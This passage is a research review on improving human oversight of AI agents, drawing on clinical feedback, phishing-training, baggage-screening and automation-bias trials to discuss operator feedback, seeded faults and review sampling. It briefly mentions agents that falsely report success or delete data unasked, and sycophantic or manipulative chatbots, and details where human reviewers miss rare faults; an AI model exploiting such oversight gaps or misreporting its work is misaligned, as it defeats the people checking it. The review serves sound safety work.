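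Feedback meant to get clinicians to do less of something has a particularly uncertain record. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce low-value care, such as needless tests. The odds of giving such care fell by 18% on average (odds ratio 0.82, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). But the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, ran from 0.48 to 1.40, so the next programme could roughly halve the odds of low-value care or raise them by 40%.

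### A feedback report for operators

Nobody appears to have tested feedback of this kind on people who approve the actions of AI agents, so any design has to borrow from the clinical trials. A monthly message to one operator might look like this:

> In October you approved 120 requests to delete data, change a live system or send files outside the company. You opened the full details of 48 of them (40%). The most careful quarter of operators doing similar work opened 85% of theirs. Most of the requests you did not open arrived when more than ten were waiting. In November, open the details of every deletion request before you approve it, and pause your low-priority agents when more than ten requests are waiting.

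The message covers only risky requests. Clinicians respond better when feedback points them to the cases that matter most. An operator who carefully reads every request to list files also has less attention left for a request to delete them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. If a deployer already works this way, the requests that reach an operator are roughly the ones to measure.

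The Cochrane findings favour comparing clinicians with top performers rather than with the team average, and feedback should show only that comparison. In *Channelling the force of audit and feedback*, Duncan, Ivers and Grimshaw discuss interviews with 19 endoscopists in England whose reports showed both local and national figures. Some of them saw no reason to change while they were level with their colleagues, even if they fell short of the national minimum.

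Feedback should compare operators with others doing similar work. Ivers and Foy constantly hear doctors complain that "my patients are different", and sometimes the doctors are right. An operator whose agents work on a live payment system likewise faces different requests from one whose agents tidy up documentation, and will soon dismiss a league table that ignores this.

Monthly feedback suits behaviour that occurs often. With 120 requests, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is small enough to show a large gap. An operator with only 30 risky requests a month would have a margin of about 17 points and should get a quarterly report instead. Agent software can record approvals automatically, so measurement should take little work once a deployer keeps logs.

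The advice has two parts because careless approval can have more than one cause. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners watch agents more or less closely depending on risk, trust and time pressure, and repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the operator wants. Telling a tired operator to concentrate is unlikely to help much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when requests pile up. Only the employer can add reviewers, so managers should see the queue figures too.

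Email is also a weak way to deliver this feedback. In a Kenyan trial that Ivers and Foy describe, hospitals with face-to-face feedback, local facilitation and supervision generally followed recommended care more often than hospitals with written feedback. The first group gave one antibiotic at the recommended once-daily dose to 89.2% of children, compared with 74.4% in the second. The trial had only eight hospitals and the packages differed in several ways, so face-to-face feedback may explain only part of the improvement. Still, a ten-minute conversation with a colleague the operator respects would take little effort, and the operator could explain what isn't in the log.

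### Faults too rare to score

The message above measures reading, but the employer wants to know whether the operator catches faults. Serious faults are too rare to measure that reliably. Suppose an operator handles 2,000 requests a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious fault, or two a month. An operator who catches half of such faults in the long run will catch both in a quarter of all months and neither in another quarter. A ranking based on those results would move equally good operators between the top and the bottom of the table by luck alone.

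A standard formula gives the number of faults, n, needed to estimate a detection rate p to within a margin w:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For a detection rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 96 faults. An operator who meets two faults a month would need four years to reach that number, by which time the company will have replaced the agent several times. A team of 24 such operators would reach it in two months. Somebody would still have to find the faults that the operators missed, because a detection rate based only on known faults is too high.

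So individuals could get figures on what they do, and the team on what it catches. Surgery offers a precedent, since serious complications are also too rare to judge people on from month to month. Ivers and Foy describe a trial that randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to carry on as usual or to receive quarterly control charts, which plot results over time so that staff can tell a real change from ordinary variation. The departments with charts also appointed local champions and drew up improvement plans. Their patients' risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other departments. In the Cochrane review, team figures were generally associated with smaller effects than individual ones, but this trial suggests that they can still help when people meet to discuss them.

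To find missed faults, a colleague could re-examine a random sample of approved actions without time pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes doing this with past cases and treating the unhurried verdict as the right answer. It also proposes using deliberately planted faults, for which the right answer is known from the start. Random sampling alone will rarely find the worst cases. At one fault per 1,000 actions, a reviewer who checks 200 will most likely find none, so the sample should be weighted heavily towards risky requests.

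### Scores that operators can game

People who know how their employer measures them can improve their numbers without improving their work. The English endoscopists described colleagues who continued an examination despite the patient's discomfort, removed growths unnecessarily or "fudged" the records to meet targets. Duncan and colleagues note that the interviewees mostly attributed this behaviour to unnamed others, so the interviews can't establish how common it is.

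Speed would be a poor score for operators because they can get faster without becoming more accurate. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. Operators could also improve a speed score by approving everything immediately.

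Counting rejections creates the opposite problem, because an operator can reach any target by rejecting harmless requests, much as an endoscopist can remove harmless growths, and the agent does not dispute the rejections. An employer that counts rejections should have a colleague re-examine some of them and report the false alarm rate next to the detection rate. Ivers and Foy call this check a balance measure and say that feedback programmes rarely include one.

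Operators can also game the reading rate in the sample message by opening a command and closing it without looking. If the measure leaves out automatically approved actions, they can reach 100% by switching on automatic approval for everything they don't want to read. But counting all those actions as unread would penalise people who may be watching the agent closely. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The fairest solution is probably to require manual approval for risky actions and measure only those.

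Employers can reduce the temptation by keeping these figures out of decisions on pay and promotion. This feedback is meant to draw on people's own wish to do well, and Ivers and Foy warn that professionals who take it as a judgment of themselves may burn out or disengage. Keeping the figures out of those decisions would be hard after a serious incident, when a manager has a record of exactly who approved what.

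Some operators will read every risky command and still approve the bad ones. More feedback is unlikely to help them. Duncan and colleagues conclude that when poor performance comes from a lack of skill, people need training in that skill.

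## Can people be trained to catch rare or disguised threats?

Training can make people better at catching rare threats, but the kind most companies use barely helps. In the largest trials, employees with anti-phishing training clicked on fake phishing emails almost as often as colleagues without it. Frequent practice with planted threats has worked better, though mostly in laboratories.

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Spotting them is more like overseeing an agent than most clinical work is. Harmful emails make up a small share of the inbox, look routine, and arrive while people are busy with something else. A developer who gets forty approval requests in an afternoon is in a similar position. But most agent faults are ordinary errors rather than deliberate deception, and operators check for problems as part of their job, while office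 workers just want to get through their email.

### Ten fake emails at a Californian hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent its staff a fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different messages in all. Employees failed the test if they clicked the link. The analysis covers 19,789 employees.

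Researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw training as soon as they clicked, a method called embedded training, and the control group saw only an error page. The training gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for. For each kind of advice, one group got a static page and another got an interactive exercise with questions.

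| What people saw after clicking | Average failure rate | Median time on page | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error page (control) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General advice, static | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Advice on that email, static | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| Advice on that email, interactive | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

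In a simple average across the ten emails, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for differences such as which emails people received, training cut the odds of failing by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could see its failure rate drop by a factor of about 17 even if it trained nobody in between.

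The training probably reduced clicks by more than 1.7 points among the people who saw it. Employees saw the training only after clicking, and 44% never clicked in the eight months. If a third of a group had already seen the training when a typical email arrived, a gap of 1.7 points across the group would mean a gap of about 5 points among those people. But an employer wants fewer clicks from the whole workforce, and by that measure the programme achieved little.

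Even when people reached the training, they often hardly looked at it. More than a third of sessions in every group ended immediately, although software that blocks page scripts may explain some of these. People completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't seem to be the reason.

The hospital system also required everyone to take a yearly security course, with videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for this course, so they compared people by how recently they had taken it. Recent trainees were no less likely to click, even though earlier studies suggest that such knowledge fades within months. Each extra 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% *lower* odds of failing, a difference that chance could explain. This comparison would miss a benefit that never faded, but such a benefit would make a yearly refresher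 unnecessary.

### The people who finished

One result looks more encouraging. In the interactive groups, people who completed an exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who saw one but didn't complete it.

But employees chose whether to finish the training. Someone who answers every question about phishing in the middle of a working day is probably careful with email already, and might have clicked on fewer phishing links even without training. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also be more likely to finish the static pages, yet those who did were no better at avoiding later phishing emails. This is weak evidence that the exercises had a real effect, because finishing a static page took only a click on a button at the bottom. Finishing an exercise meant answering all the questions, which may have selected for more careful people.

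Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because employees were assigned to a format at random. The two interactive groups failed 12.0% of the time on average and the two static groups 12.1%. That doesn't rule out a benefit for those who finished the interactive training. Only about a fifth of interactive sessions were completed, so even a real benefit would barely change the group's average. A trial could settle this by requiring a random half of employees to finish.

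### Results from other companies

The Californian trial is one of the more favourable ones. In a less favourable one, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company who received eight fake emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the untrained half.

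The page may have reassured people. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered it said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Operators may similarly relax if a course leaves them believing that someone else will catch the serious faults.

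A smaller trial found some benefit. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Among employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of a group given embedded training. The difference was statistically significant, but it was between about ten people in the control group and one in the trained group.

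Another group in that trial got an email the next morning instead of a training page. The email warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and it worked at least as well as the page. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, and that the content of the training adds little. But the warning also went to the employee's manager, so fear of looking bad may have contributed. Compulsory training for people who failed twice brought no significant further improvement.

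*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory training that employees at an American financial technology company took before any fake phishing email arrived. The click rate was 10.6% for people who had watched lecture videos, 10.4% for those who had also done interactive exercises, and 9.8% for those with no training. An early poster from the project, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), stated that interactive training increased reporting of phishing by 37%. In the full study, the reporting rates were 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without training, which was not a significant difference.

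That trial had 12,511 participants, but its evidence is weaker because only 462 of them were untrained. The untrained group's click rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way, so training could have produced a benefit as large as the one in California without it showing up in the results. Training may also have helped with the hardest emails and hurt with the easiest, but the control group is too small for that pattern to be reliable.

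Many older studies found that training works. Ho and colleagues point out that most were laboratory studies, in which volunteers might spend 15 minutes on the material. Some workplace studies only tracked click rates over time, without a control group, so the improvement could have come from later emails being easier to spot. The laboratory results may still be correct for people who pay attention. In one 2017 experiment listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about what the sender wants from them, worked better than either more rules or no training. For an operator, the equivalent would be to ask, before approving a command, why the agent needs it.

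Two other measures in the 2021 company study did better than its training page. Employees whose fake emails carried a short warning banner clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those without one. The company put banners only on the fake emails, though, so people may have learned that a banner meant a test. The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, at least one would probably report it within five minutes, soon enough for the company to protect many of the others. Operators could help protect one another in the same way if reporting a faulty agent were as easy.

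These trials judged training mainly by how often people fell for fake emails. Employees could improve that score by ignoring every unexpected message, including legitimate ones. In the 2021 study, staff reported 7,191 real emails, and about half were harmless.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Airport security officers have a clearer task than office workers, because finding threats is their job, but rare threats are still easy to miss. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same pattern in radiologists and working baggage screeners.

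Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. It has much less effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless items, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Signal detection theory measures this caution with a quantity called the criterion, c:

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

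A higher c means a person is less inclined to say that something is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, and a screener's ability, d′, is 3. With c near 0, the screener finds 93% of the weapons and wrongly stops 6.4% of the harmless bags, missing about one weapon and searching 63 bags needlessly. With c near 1, the same screener finds 70% of the weapons and wrongly stops 0.7% of the harmless bags, missing three weapons and searching 7 bags needlessly.

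A screener who is cautious about flagging bags makes far fewer mistakes in total. Anyone who counts all mistakes equally will therefore come to flag fewer bags, even though missing a weapon is much worse than searching a bag needlessly. An operator who approves nearly everything an AI agent proposes may likewise be avoiding needless interventions at the risk of missing a serious threat.

People also tend to stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, and slowing them down doesn't solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including an enforced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people where they hadn't looked. An approval button that stays disabled for five seconds also enforces a delay, so it could fail too.

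Ordinary feedback can make people worse at catching rare threats. If they get feedback on every decision, they almost always learn that they were right to find nothing. Caruso and colleagues review experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more cautious about reporting rare targets when they got feedback on each decision, but not when they got none.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

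Wolfe and colleagues later used simulated airport X-rays to test seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only one worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The researchers interrupted the long search for rare weapons with short bursts in which half the images contained one, and told people after each image whether they had been right. People then found more of the weapons when the ordinary search resumed, but also raised more false alarms.

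Becker and colleagues tested the same idea with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Some students also had a burst of 50 practice images in the middle of the session, half of them with a T. Others had 50 practice images scattered through the session, all with a T. Both kinds of practice raised detection in the ordinary images by about the same amount.

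False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout and did not rise significantly, unlike in Wolfe's experiment. A T is much easier to tell from an L than a gun is from a hairdryer, so people had little reason to raise false alarms. With real agent output, operators who caught more threats would probably also make more needless stops.

Two more experiments by the same team show the limits of this method. When people looked for both a T and an O, practice helped most with whichever letter had appeared more often in the practice images. Eye tracking suggested that practice drew people's eyes towards shapes like those they had practised on, without making them inspect more of the display. An operator who practises on dangerous deletion commands may therefore get better at spotting those but remain just as likely to miss a leaked password.

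The team also tested whether the feedback was necessary. They concluded that practice helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have used a version of scattered practice for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fictional threats.

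Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats inserted into X-ray images at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past security. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests.

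Fictional threats therefore measure a real skill, provided there are enough of them. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of the longer one. By this formula, an airport would need about 170 insertions per screener for a reliability of 0.8 and about 390 for 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the score has consequences for the individual.

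The method may also improve screeners' skill, but this is less certain. All the screeners in this study encountered fictional threats, so it had no comparison group. The laboratory results make a benefit plausible, but they came from students looking for letters in a single session. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a related idea and found that inserting known cases improved sensitivity no more than the usual safeguard of having two people examine each image. That is a demanding comparison, and inserted cases might still help someone who works alone, as most operators do.

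Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that unrealistic projected images may also undermine the method. A screener could learn to recognise a badly pasted picture instead of a gun. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

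### What the phishing training lacked

The usual advice is to give people realistic practice, prompt feedback and plenty of repetition. Embedded phishing training already provides much of the realism and prompt feedback, since the fake emails look like real ones and the lesson appears seconds after the mistake. It differs most clearly from airport screening in the amount of repetition. Employees in the four trained groups at UC San Diego Health had roughly one training session each over the trial, often lasting less than ten seconds. Screeners at the European airport each faced an average of about 1,650 fictional threats over four years.

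The office workers also mostly read about phishing instead of practising. The interactive exercises were optional, and few people finished them. Neither the reading nor the exercises came close to the deliberate practice that worked for trainee surgeons.

Immediate feedback seems to help only when people also encounter enough threats. Telling an operator after each of 1,000 approvals that nothing was wrong would mostly teach them that checking is a waste of time. Planting faults in the agent's work, called seeded faults, would make the feedback more useful because some of it would be about faults the operator had missed.

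These comparisons are between different jobs, and no workplace trial has varied realism, feedback and repetition separately. Screeners may also respond better to practice because searching is their job. Repetition has the strongest support, since showing people targets more often raised detection in controlled experiments, while most other remedies failed.

Planted threats will be harder to make realistic for agents than for luggage, because a gun has a recognisable shape, while an agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has thought to plant. Teaching people what normal looks like might help. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items, and could then search simulated bags effectively for threats they had not trained on. Operators might likewise study many sound database migrations, so that they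 notice an unusual step even if it matches no known fault.

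## Does training stop people from accepting wrong AI advice?

Short lessons about the limits of AI don't reliably stop people from accepting its mistakes. In one randomised trial, such a lesson mainly led people to reject more good advice. People who encounter real failures during training do better, but mostly at catching the kind of failure they have already seen.

The experiments on this question resemble an operator's work more closely than phishing tests or baggage screening do, because participants judged a machine's output. But in most of them, participants judged a single answer, such as a diagnosis or the solution to a puzzle, whereas an agent takes many steps. Most of the experiments were also small.

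### Warnings and first-hand experience

Researchers were studying automation bias in aviation and industrial control long before chatbots existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed that work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that simple practice did not overcome complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, typically while busy with other tasks.

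Training could still reduce a bias that it can't prevent, and Manzey's own laboratory had found some evidence of this two years earlier. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The aid could miss a fault or give the wrong diagnosis.

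The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of them then practised with an aid that worked perfectly. The other half practised with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it failed.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and had met silent failures |
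|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault that the aid did not report | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault that the aid did not report | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone helped students little with the first silent fault, even though it included exact instructions. After one real failure, they had learned about as much as the other group had learned during practice. With the better training, students learned this before their first real failure, which matters a lot if an operator's first failure would wipe a database.

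However, practice with silent failures made no difference to how students handled wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. They seem to have judged each function of the aid separately. An operator who has practised with agents that falsely report success may therefore be no better prepared for an agent that deletes something without asking.

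More checking would have helped most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis. On the earlier faults, they had looked at about half of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that proved it wrong. Telling them to check more would not have helped, because they needed to get better at interpreting the evidence. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough.

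### Trained doctors and planted errors

People also remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice after a much longer course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registry entry, as reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required the training to include hands-on practice.

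Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians were randomly assigned to get either the original recommendations or a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group saw errors in only three of them. If those errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28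 points in the cases where they appeared.

The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone in it had been trained. These physicians lost 14 points on average. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the training halved the damage; if 14, it achieved nothing; and if 7, it did harm. The results fit all three possibilities equally well. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to give the same flawed recommendations to untrained physicians as well.

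The effect may also have little to do with AI, because a colleague's mistaken note might mislead a physician just as badly. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice from ChatGPT with right advice from it. They could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of error without a group that got the same wrong advice under a human's name.

If people are vulnerable to wrong information in general, practice in testing any suggestion against the evidence may help more than lessons on how language models work. But trained staff would be no safer if their vulnerability were general, since they would still follow the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes the trial among studies that are too few or too limited in design to establish how large or lasting such harm is.

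The same group ran another trial that seems more favourable to training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained to use language models diagnosed cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

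*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found almost no benefit from access to a model. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to Sánchez. The 20-hour course may not explain why the two trials' results differ, because neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones. The Pakistani physicians also had far more room to improve, since those without a model scored only 43%.

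The Pakistani trial also suggests that too much suspicion can do harm. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so the physicians must sometimes have rejected good advice, not asked for it, or not asked in a way that produced it. Training that only made them more suspicious might have widened that gap.

Changing what trained physicians see on the screen can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that showing physicians cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's recommendations raised their scores by 7.6 points.

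### Trials that assigned the training itself

Comparing people who already know about AI with people who don't gives contradictory answers. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely to follow an AI's treatment recommendation as those who knew it very well. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did. People who know about AI also differ from others in many other ways, so researchers have to assign training at random to measure its effect.

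Researchers also have to measure two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. An operator's detection rate is 100% minus their over-reliance rate, and their false alarm rate is their under-reliance rate.

Puppart and Aru measured both in a small randomised trial with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. The trained group read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. The control group read only a general introduction. All the students then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT solution they could use or reject. Half of the solutions were wrong.

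| Result | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in wrong solutions accepted, but the difference in right solutions rejected was statistically significant. Over the eight puzzles, trained students misjudged whether to use ChatGPT about 3.4 times on average, and the control group about 3.0 times. The group averages give a d′ (a measure of how well students distinguished right solutions from wrong ones) of about 0.37 for the trained students and 0.73 for the control group. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. The trained students still felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely.

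The trial was too small to rule out a real reduction in over-reliance. The confidence interval calculated from its figures runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. However, Puppart and Aru dropped five students who had read the training text in under 30 seconds, which should have made the training look more effective than it was.

Asking the students to slow down might not have solved the problem, because those who took longer over ChatGPT's solutions tended to reject more of the right ones as well as more of the wrong ones.

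Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite had better results. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by giving people a short text explaining that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier research.

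The content of the warning may also matter. Chiang and Yin told people when to be suspicious. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested a general call for distrust. Participants classified images with AI advice that the researchers gradually made less accurate. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

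### Longer and more active lessons

A few minutes of reading is a weak test of training, and more active lessons have had some success. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to a video on the history of AI or an interactive tutorial. People in the tutorial played the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing between responses to earn a reward. They also learned how such models can persuade and manipulate.

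Each participant then used a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, with a wide confidence interval of 4% to 65%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so people may have become more resistant to AI in general, which helps when a request is fraudulent but not when it is sound.

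Fan and colleagues argue that people did tell the requests apart. Among those who paid, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the tutorial also influenced who paid, so these groups aren't comparable. The comparison between employees who finished a phishing exercise and those who gave up has the same weakness.

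Another trial tested whether people can learn to get better advice in the first place. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by how useful they would be in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a video on AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned tips against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism.

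The tips against sycophancy made the chatbot much less likely to put a person's wrong choices in the same positions as the person had (odds ratio 0.26). But it still repeated the wrong choices themselves about as often, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Every group received some training, so the trial compares two courses and provides little evidence about the value of either. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI and prompting may not be enough. Agent operators face a similar problem, since an agent that accepts a mistaken assumption in its instructions may base a whole task on it.

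*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from a two-hour workshop at a French school. Much of the workshop was practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and a group of pupils who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts lacked important information.

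| Pupils' behaviour | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who attended the workshop became 15 points less likely to accept a poor prompt and only 5 points less likely to accept a good one, which is roughly what an employer would want from operators. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. The workshop had not used the science problems, so in this case the skill carried over to new material.

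The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The difference between the effects on poor and good prompts was not itself statistically significant, so the workshop may partly have made pupils more likely to reject any prompt. The classes that attended were chosen by timetable rather than at random. The final analysis covers 116 pupils and leaves out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test, so those who remained may have been more diligent. Clerc and colleagues also tested the pupils after only two days. Still, a workshop built around judging and correcting a chatbot's work looks more promising than a text about its weaknesses.

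### Teaching people where a model fails

People can know that a model sometimes fails without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a language model was right most of the time but not always, then let them check its answers online. Checking online made people more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. It might be more useful to teach people which kinds of task the model gets wrong.

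People can at least learn which uses to avoid. In an Australian trial with 592 participants, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*). Both made people less willing to ask it high-risk questions without changing their willingness to ask low-risk ones. But the trial measured what people intended to do, and they may behave differently when they are worried about a symptom.

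Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach failure patterns more systematically. They used software to find groups of tasks that an AI system did badly, described each group in words and taught the descriptions to users. The lessons made people more accurate when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not when they answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

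Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered to teach. To check, they used two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = failures that fit the pattern / all failures

error ratio = failures that fit the pattern / successes that fit the pattern

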